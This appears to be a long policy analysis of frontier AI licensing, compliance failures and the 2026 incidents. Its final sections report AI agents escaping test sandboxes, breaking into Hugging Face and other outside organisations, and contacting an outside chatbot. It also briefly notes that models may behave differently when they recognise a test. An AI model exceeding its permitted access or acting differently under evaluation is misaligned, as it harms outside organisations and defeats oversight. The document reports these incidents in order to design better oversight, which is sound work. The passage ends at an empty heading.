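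Assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently can understate the risk of approving several dangerous models. If every reviewer relies on a test with the same blind spot, their mistakes will tend to occur together. The average number of dangerous models among 50 approvals would still be about 0.23, but the chances of having none and of having several would both be higher.

A developer might also resubmit a refused model without changing it. If every developer did this once, and a new panel's errors were independent of the first panel's, a dangerous model's chance of approval would rise from 20% to 36%. The share of approved models that are dangerous would rise to 0.74%. A licensing law should therefore make developers fix a problem before they reapply.

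Of the 114 refusals, 98 are mistakes, which could be the agency's biggest political problem. Companies could point to many harmless products that officials held back, but nobody could point to the disasters that the other 16 refusals prevented.

### Does the United States already require approval?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a new bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach by requiring approval before release. This is wrong as a statement about the law, because Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) and the administration has ruled out mandatory licences.

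The claim is better supported as a description of what officials have done. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch, and regards this as government approval in practice. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also describes the Commerce Department using an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, calls the result "ad hoc governance", in which vetting is formally voluntary but the White House makes the final decisions on release.

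Hashim and colleagues are therefore right that the government has controlled some releases. But these cases involved two companies in mid-2026, and they don't show that every frontier model needed approval then or that the practice continued. A licensing law would go further by requiring every covered developer to apply, and it could also make officials publish their standards and explain refusals. In August, Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque.

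### Five federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress and one AI company had proposed at least five ways to let the federal government stop a model. None is law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Crowell & Moring describe a different SAFE AI Act from Senator Mark Warner. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a plan for federal charters.

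| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a model | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Lack of approval | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Tests come before internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | The July version's emergency orders can stop it |
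| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A court order based on a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass harm | An order can cover use as well as release |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Government facilities | Failure to demonstrate safety | Approval applies to release |

Schiff's MONITOR bill is the closest of the three congressional bills to drug approval. He wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard. The bill relies on IVOs, the private assessors that California is also preparing to approve, so it faces the problem of who chooses and pays them.

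SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. An evaluator on site can see failed tests and half-trained models, and hear staff arguing about a risk that never appears in a report. She can also object before the company starts using a model internally. But she would spend years among the people she is supposed to check, and she might hope to work for them later. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk of bias, but developers would worry about evaluators taking their secrets to competitors.

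SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders.

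FRONTIER has a narrower trigger. According to Crowell & Moring, the July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use only if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, describes a second route, in which a verifier finds a product too dangerous and an attorney general asks a court to block it. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, supported the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems right, because testers who find a dangerous ability can rarely tell when someone will use it.

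According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, only "very large" developers would have to keep an IVO for continuing assessment. Roughly five companies meet that definition, which requires at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Hashim and colleagues say the revision still has no binding federal safety standards.

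Anthropic's draft makes it hardest to stop a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The model with the unclear cyber tests would probably go on sale under this draft, whereas officials could delay its release under MONITOR.

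Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the judge would not have to defer to them or to Commerce. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't mention the harm from failing to block it.

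There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge, since the administration had already shut down Anthropic's models under a law meant for exports, and a government that can stop any model can also punish a company it dislikes. But a court could review a refusal after officials make it. Requiring the government to win the case first leaves the model on the market during the case. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed something stricter, including risk assessments before training or internal deployment and evaluators with "employee-like access", Common Dreams reports.

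Jayapal's plan would license the company as well as the model. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown directly. The plan doesn't yet define an "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses it would cover.

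Hashim and colleagues give a timetable only for SAFE. Jayapal's plan has no start date because it isn't a bill yet. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other duties would begin after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the Secretary would have to decide on emergency orders without the evaluators or standards that the bill is supposed to provide.

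### Objections to licensing

Licensing requires officials to judge whether a model is safe, but there is no agreed method for doing so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner piece cites this gap as the reason to license private verifiers, who could compete to invent better tests. That might help over time, but a verifier applying for its first licence wouldn't have the missing tests either.

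Officials can reduce risk even without good tests or a complete theory of AI safety. They can check whether a developer has secured its weights, limit the first release to a small group of users, and refuse a model that has already shown dangerous behaviour. But the word "licensed" may lead customers to believe that officials know more than they do, so the licence should state which dangers officials could not rule out.

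Even with good methods, the government might not have enough people who can apply them. Smith notes that machine learning expertise is concentrated in companies and universities. He suggests using contractors at first and building up permanent staff, perhaps with help from the Energy Department's national laboratories. Third Way thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. To reach FRONTIER's top tier, a company must spend $10 billion on AI development in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. CAISI's budget is less than half a percent of that yearly figure. Congress could raise the budget quickly, but recruiting people from companies that pay far more would be harder.

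Scarce expertise raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. If only the companies understand the technology, officials will depend on them for information and perhaps for their next jobs. Large companies can also afford paperwork whose cost would ruin a small competitor. Smith warns that excessively complex rules could keep a few firms dominant. The usual answer is to license only the largest developers, as FRONTIER's top tier would, but a smaller company might then train a dangerous model without a review.

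Jayapal's plan, by contrast, would weaken today's leaders by stopping companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. But a new company would need a charter to enter the business, and having Congress approve each large company's charter would give lobbyists an obvious target.

Any review also delays useful models, including ones that could help defend computers against attack. Deadlines are a common remedy, but the law has to specify what happens if officials miss one. If the developer may then release the model automatically, an understaffed agency will end up approving models it hasn't finished reviewing. Conditional approval is better because it lets some people use the model while the review continues. Some delay may be desirable. Common Dreams reports that Amodei has suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model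 to build more advanced ones.

Critics also worry that strict rules would let other countries get ahead. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Schiff, by contrast, argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that companies can't sustain voluntary restraint while their rivals press ahead. A licence would solve this problem among American companies, because all of them would have to wait.

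An American release licence would do less about foreign models. It could cover a Chinese model sold in the United States, but it couldn't stop the Chinese government from using the same model at home. How much this matters depends on how far ahead American companies are, and on whether the danger comes from foreign models or American ones, since being ahead wouldn't protect a company from losing control of its own model.

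Stolen weights are the hardest case for a release licence, because a thief can use them without one. Officials can respond by requiring developers to secure the weights from the start of training. Open release, where a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, is a different problem. Officials can't withdraw published weights, so they would have to judge in advance everything that people might later turn the model into. They should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety than for a model that stays on its developer's servers. For the most capable models, that could amount to a ban on open release, and independent researchers who need the weights would lose access to them.

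## How can a company comply and still be unsafe?

Under licences, audits and compute rules, someone checks a company's conduct against a written requirement. Lawmakers hope that a company that meets the requirement will also be safe. Experience in older industries shows at least four ways a company can comply and still be unsafe, and all four are possible under frontier AI laws.

### Rules that stop fitting their purpose

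Most rules, including compute thresholds, rely on proxies. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

One of its cases is a 1992 American law on copying music at home. Congress expected people to make copies on digital tape, so it required the price of digital recorders to include a royalty. But the law's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A few years later a company began selling the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from a computer. The record industry sued and lost. The appeals court admitted that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but it found the wording clear. The Rio's maker had complied with the law, but the law no longer did what Congress wanted.

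Nvidia deliberately exploited a similar gap in AI rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips so they wouldn't need a licence and sold the new versions there. The modified chips were still useful for training advanced models, and Commerce took a year to restrict them.

The Institute recommends that lawmakers write a rule's purpose into its text, regularly review whether the proxy still works, and let agencies update it quickly. It concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses help, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Fast updates also leave outsiders less time to point out mistakes.

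### Doing well only on the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met United States emissions limits when regulators tested them in a laboratory. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads and found that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The company had installed software that recognised the laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls up only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the extra pollution in the United States had caused about 59 early deaths.

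Volkswagen passed the test by using software that the law prohibited. Other carmakers got some of the same benefit legally. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia tests, compared the official carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars with their emissions on the road. The gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015, as official emissions improved much more than emissions on the road. The group attributed much of this growth to carmakers' increasing use of the flexibility that the test procedure allowed.

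*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the same pressure exists in AI, where companies organise development around benchmarks and safety audits that their competitors can also see. When developers outgrow or game a test, the usual response is to build a better one. Gasser and colleagues think this helps but treats each failure as a local technical fault, when the cause is the whole system. A frontier model can also behave differently once it recognises a test, even if nobody at the company programmed it to.

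European regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal by adding tests on the road. A regulator could similarly check AI models in ordinary use, but it would first have to know which harms to look for, as the West Virginia team knew which gas to measure.

### Paperwork in place of inquiry

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify dangers like this one.

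*The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the British government, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work as a documentation exercise. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left more than 40% of the listed hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

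Someone might have asked whether the Nimrod was safe if it had not had a safety case, but with one in place, officials could believe that others had already answered the question. Haddon-Cave thought that a good safety case would have saved the crew, so the failure lay more with the people doing the work than with safety cases as such.

Sociologists use the term "symbolic compliance" for a milder form of this, in which an organisation adopts the visible signs of obeying a law without changing much of what it does. In *Working Law* (2016), Lauren Edelman describes how American employers responded to civil rights laws by creating anti-discrimination policies and complaint offices. Judges then began to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Courts could come to accept an AI company's safety framework, risk committee and published test results as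 evidence of safety in the same way. These measures might also be excellent, so a judge would have to look at what they had changed.

### When the company does the regulator's checking

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

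The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, who still worked for a company hurrying to compete with Airbus. According to a 2020 House of Representatives committee report, 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey reported undue pressure. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. It admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had learned of the change and hidden it from the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

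That concealment was a breach, but the committee didn't think it fully explained the crashes. Boeing and the FAA had both maintained that the aircraft complied with the certification rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed.

Despite these crashes, delegation has a good record. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades because it never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and during that time flying on American airlines became extremely safe. AI regulators have even fewer experts, so they will probably have to delegate too. They can still have their own staff check the most dangerous components and require companies to report late changes.

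### Breaking your own rules in California

California's SB 53 also leaves developers to write their own standard. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its unreleased weights, but the Act doesn't require any particular threshold or safeguard.

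A developer breaches the Act if it

- doesn't publish or submit a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework,
- doesn't report a critical safety incident, or
- doesn't follow its own framework.

The rule on false statements exempts a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in every 53 minutes. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

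Under the invented framework discussed earlier, any model that answers more than 60% of a set of virology questions needs extra safeguards. If a company's new model scores 66% and the company releases it without the safeguards, the company has broken its framework and could face a penalty. But it could instead raise the threshold to 70% and then release the same model to the public without the safeguards, while still complying with its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The company can't lie about its reasons, but no official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

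This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to testing every model each month against 500 specific questions has many more ways to break its framework than one that commits to "regular and appropriate testing". The more careful company therefore carries more legal risk, at least until the state sets a minimum.

A developer can weaken its own commitments, as Anthropic did in 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to stop developing more dangerous models if the company lacked adequate safeguards for them. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful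 ones would set the pace. The new version also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent this. Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with the Act and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, which shows that a company can put its most demanding promises in a document the state doesn't enforce. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's framework under the Act, the company would only have had to publish the change and explain it.

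A company that revises a promise openly is easier to hold to account than one that quietly breaks it, and the argument about competitors is serious. But a pledge to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and the most obvious reason is that it would lose ground to a rival, so the new policy removed the pledge in the situation where the public most needed it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, not as a complete safety law. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving the government ways to verify their claims. The paper recommends that California strengthen this verification, and it treats how detailed companies' frameworks should be as a question the state still has to settle. SB 53 does require companies to put their plans in writing, report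 incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. These requirements make a weak framework easier to notice, but someone would still need the legal power to reject it.

### What the EU Code of Practice entitles a company to

The EU's AI Act leaves most of the detail of its systemic-risk duties to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies until official European technical standards exist. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the European Commission that it meets its duties in some other adequate way.

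The Code is therefore a convenient route to compliance, but it does not give companies immunity. It states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows the technical standards, and only for the duties those standards cover. Signing the Code still has practical benefits, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and may take their commitments into account when it sets fines.

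Signatories write their own frameworks, as in California, and choose the criteria for an acceptable risk. But they commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks fail those criteria, and to send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of any change to the framework within five business days. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict or withdraw a model. A company that raised its virology threshold from 60% to 70% would therefore have to defend the change to an official who could act on it. How well this protects people depends on whether the Commission is willing to call a threshold wrong, and its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026.

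### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has a longer record with AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The audit reports an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

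American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply fully, though it might face legal trouble under other laws.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for these audits as job seekers would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its pages on two job sites. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

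We can't conclude from the study that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same software and reach different answers because one gives the score more weight. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool at all, might have sent its notices by email, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public can't tell which of these is true. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

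The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect. But by November 2024, even after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The good published results may therefore reflect which employers publish more than how fair the tools are.

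Missing data can also make an audit result look better. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 30 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected six. Including them would lower the women's rate to 48 out of 130 and the ratio to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues show that the ratios in many published audits could fall below 0.8 once missing people are counted.

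The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of its enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The responsible agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

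The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes employers who stopped using automated tools even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether this made hiring fairer is unknown, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require audits of them.

SB 53 uses a count of training computation, which leaves a company much less room than the New York law does to decide that the law doesn't apply. But it shares the New York law's other main weakness, because it requires companies to disclose information without setting a minimum standard for what they disclose.

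### Can a certificate make people careless?

Compliance may do too little, and it could also do harm if other people take fewer precautions because they trust it.

Suppose an AI system makes ten dangerous errors in every million uses, and its customers catch half of them. Five errors get through. The developer then improves the system to pass a certification, which brings the errors down to eight. If customers go on catching half, only four get through. But if they see the certificate and check less carefully, so that they catch only 30%, the number is

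8 × (1 − 0.3) = 5.6.

The system has become safer, but its users are worse off. In this example, the certificate does more harm than good if customers' checks catch fewer than 37.5% of the errors.

There is good evidence that people read too much into certificates and audits. Gerchick and colleagues recount that when New York's law took effect, news outlets told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law did not require them to prove this. Before 2008, investors bought bundles of risky loans because a rating agency had called them safe.

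The evidence that people generally offset a safety measure by taking more risks is weaker. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars would drive more dangerously and cancel out much of the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in 2003 using American seat belt laws. They found that seat belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless. AI companies may behave differently, because a careless driver may get hurt, while a company that stops checking a certified model may be passing the risk to strangers. The claim that certificates will make people careless about frontier AI is reasonable but still needs evidence.

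Regulators could measure the effect directly, by recording how much checking customers do before and after a model gets its certificate.

### Two kinds of rule that reduced harm

Some of the best evidence that compliance is not mostly for show comes from workplace inspections in California. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there, so a simple comparison can make inspected companies look more dangerous than others. But California also chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. According to the Department of Labor's summary, the study looked at how each group changed over time.

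Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected companies had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or company survival. They could have missed a small effect, but large losses would probably have shown up.

The study measures the effect of adding inspections to existing rules. It is strong evidence that inspecting companies can make workers safer, but much of the harm remained. Workplaces that had a random inspection still had about 91 injuries for every 100 at workplaces without one.

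The researchers could detect a 9% improvement only because injuries are common. If injuries are independent, the number a study needs in the comparison group, for an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall at the usual level of significance, is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.91) / 0.09² ≈ 1,850.

Nobody will ever observe 1,850 AI catastrophes, so if an AI rule reduced the risk of catastrophe by 9%, or by 50%, nobody could confirm it by counting disasters.

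Some pollution rules are a closer parallel to SB 53. From the late 1980s, 14 American states passed rules for factories that used toxic chemicals. Each factory has to study its own processes and write its own plan for reducing risk, but the state doesn't set a pollution target or prescribe equipment. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, calls this approach management-based regulation. A sceptic might expect the plans to go unread.

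Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, before and after the rules took effect. She estimated that the planning requirement reduced reported toxic releases by about 30%, although the effect was clear only for roughly the first six years. One likely explanation is that factories found the cheap improvements early. Managers who have to study their waste may discover that they are paying for chemicals they throw away.

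This evidence supports laws that make companies write their own plans, but it is weaker than the evidence on inspections. The states chose to adopt the rules and may have differed from the others in ways that Bennear couldn't fully account for. The factories also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted such programmes and also found strong evidence that they can affect pollution. But it cautions that reported releases may go up or down when monitoring improves, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. For example, a factory that expects someone to check its figures may start reporting pollution that it used to leave out.

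The factories could also weigh their chemicals every year to see whether a plan had worked, and saving chemicals often saved them money. An AI company that writes a plan to prevent catastrophic misuse of its model, however, will usually see no catastrophe in the following year, whether the plan was good or bad. Following the plan may also delay a profitable release.

### When compliance and safety move together

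The inspection and pollution rules dealt with countable harms, and the results arrived soon enough for companies and officials to learn from them. California's inspectors also had no stake in the companies they visited and could order repairs and impose fines. Local Law 144 and SB 53 have these advantages to a much smaller degree.

| Rule | What shows whether it works | How soon | Who checks | Penalty |
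|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplace rules | Injuries and compensation costs | Within a few years | State inspectors | Fines and orders to fix hazards |
| State pollution planning | Weight of chemicals released | Every year | Mostly the factories themselves | Varies by state |
| New York City's hiring law | Impact ratios, often incomplete | Every year | Auditors hired by employers | Up to $1,500 a day per violation |
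| SB 53, for catastrophic risk | No direct measure | Perhaps only after a disaster | The attorney general, mostly from company documents | Up to $1 million per violation |

A penalty also has to be likely. If a company gains $5 million by breaking a rule and has a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine, its average loss is $100,000, a fiftieth of the gain. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the company on financial grounds alone. Losing its licence could easily cost that much, and so could damage to its reputation if customers hear of the breach and care about it.

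Regulators can measure some AI risks much as they measure workplace injuries. They can track how often outsiders get past a model's safeguards, how long the developer takes to fix each weakness, and how many employees can copy the weights. The results come within weeks, and an independent team can repeat the measurements. Rules on these subjects have a good chance of making models harder to misuse or steal, as long as regulators keep changing the tests so that companies can't prepare for one version.

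No such count exists for a model that hides its aims or an attack that needs to succeed only once, so a company can follow every rule for years without anyone learning whether the rules worked. Regulators must then rely more on limits that hold even if the company's assessment is wrong, such as keeping a new model away from the systems that control its own security. An inspector can check whether a company has imposed that limit without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

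## Would these rules have prevented the incidents of 2026?

Cutting a model off from the internet during a test should protect outsiders even if the developer has misjudged the model. In 2026 this isolation failed at more than one frontier developer, and AI models got into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. The incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes most AI laws aim to prevent, but they show which models the rules cover, who hears about a problem, and how soon.

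### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI tests how well its models can hack, it turns off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. During one of these tests in July, agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. An internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating with each other, and testing resumed. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover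 the connection the next day, and the company disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

Disclosure therefore took two days from the alert, ten days from the break-in, or about eight weeks from the first signs. A reporting law has to specify which event starts the reporting period. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the longest interval and reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

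### Anthropic's search, and other cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) dates the incidents to between April and July, so the earliest went unnoticed for about three months.

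Anthropic had looked through 141,006 test runs and found six that mattered, as Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only a small chance of seeing any of the six:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 4%.

An auditor who sampled runs would have had to read about 15,400 of them for an even chance of finding an incident. Anthropic's search of all the records produced results in about a day, so a duty to search them every month would probably have exposed the earliest incident much sooner than an annual audit that relied on sampling.

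Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local also reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes another OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

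In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press instead links it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

| Incident | Above a compute threshold? | Released? | State audit due? | Reporting duty | Who found it | Time to public disclosure |
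|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Not known | Main model, no | No | None, according to a California official | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its tests | 10 days after the break-in |
| Anthropic: three organisations, April–July | Not known | At least one model, no | No | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local | Anthropic | 6 days after discovery, about three months or more after the earliest |
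| Meta: outside organisations | Not known | Not known | No | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI: German website, May | Not known | Not known | No | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local | Not known, but Reuters made it public | More than three months |
| OpenAI: post on GitHub | Not known | No | No | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI: training run, September | Not known | Not known | No | Not known | Not known | About 5 days |

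No state audit was due because Illinois's requirement doesn't start until 2028. The compute column is empty because the companies' accounts don't give the models' training compute. OpenAI says its research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether training either model took more than 10^26 FLOP. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told an August hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when the bill passed.

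### A release licence would have missed the main model

OpenAI could have obeyed a release licence and still had the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI (2026) describes the main model as an internal prototype, so the company would not have applied for permission to release it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that one of the three models involved in Anthropic's incidents was also internal.

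Licensing could increase this risk. Officials deciding whether to allow a release would want the model's hacking ability tested with its safeguards turned off, and each test would give the model a chance to leave the test environment. This is another reason for an internal deployment licence to set conditions on testing.

Judging by OpenAI's own review, such conditions might include monitoring models during tests. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. Even so, a developer can monitor a test without restoring the safeguards that would hide what the model can do.

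### What the reporting laws required

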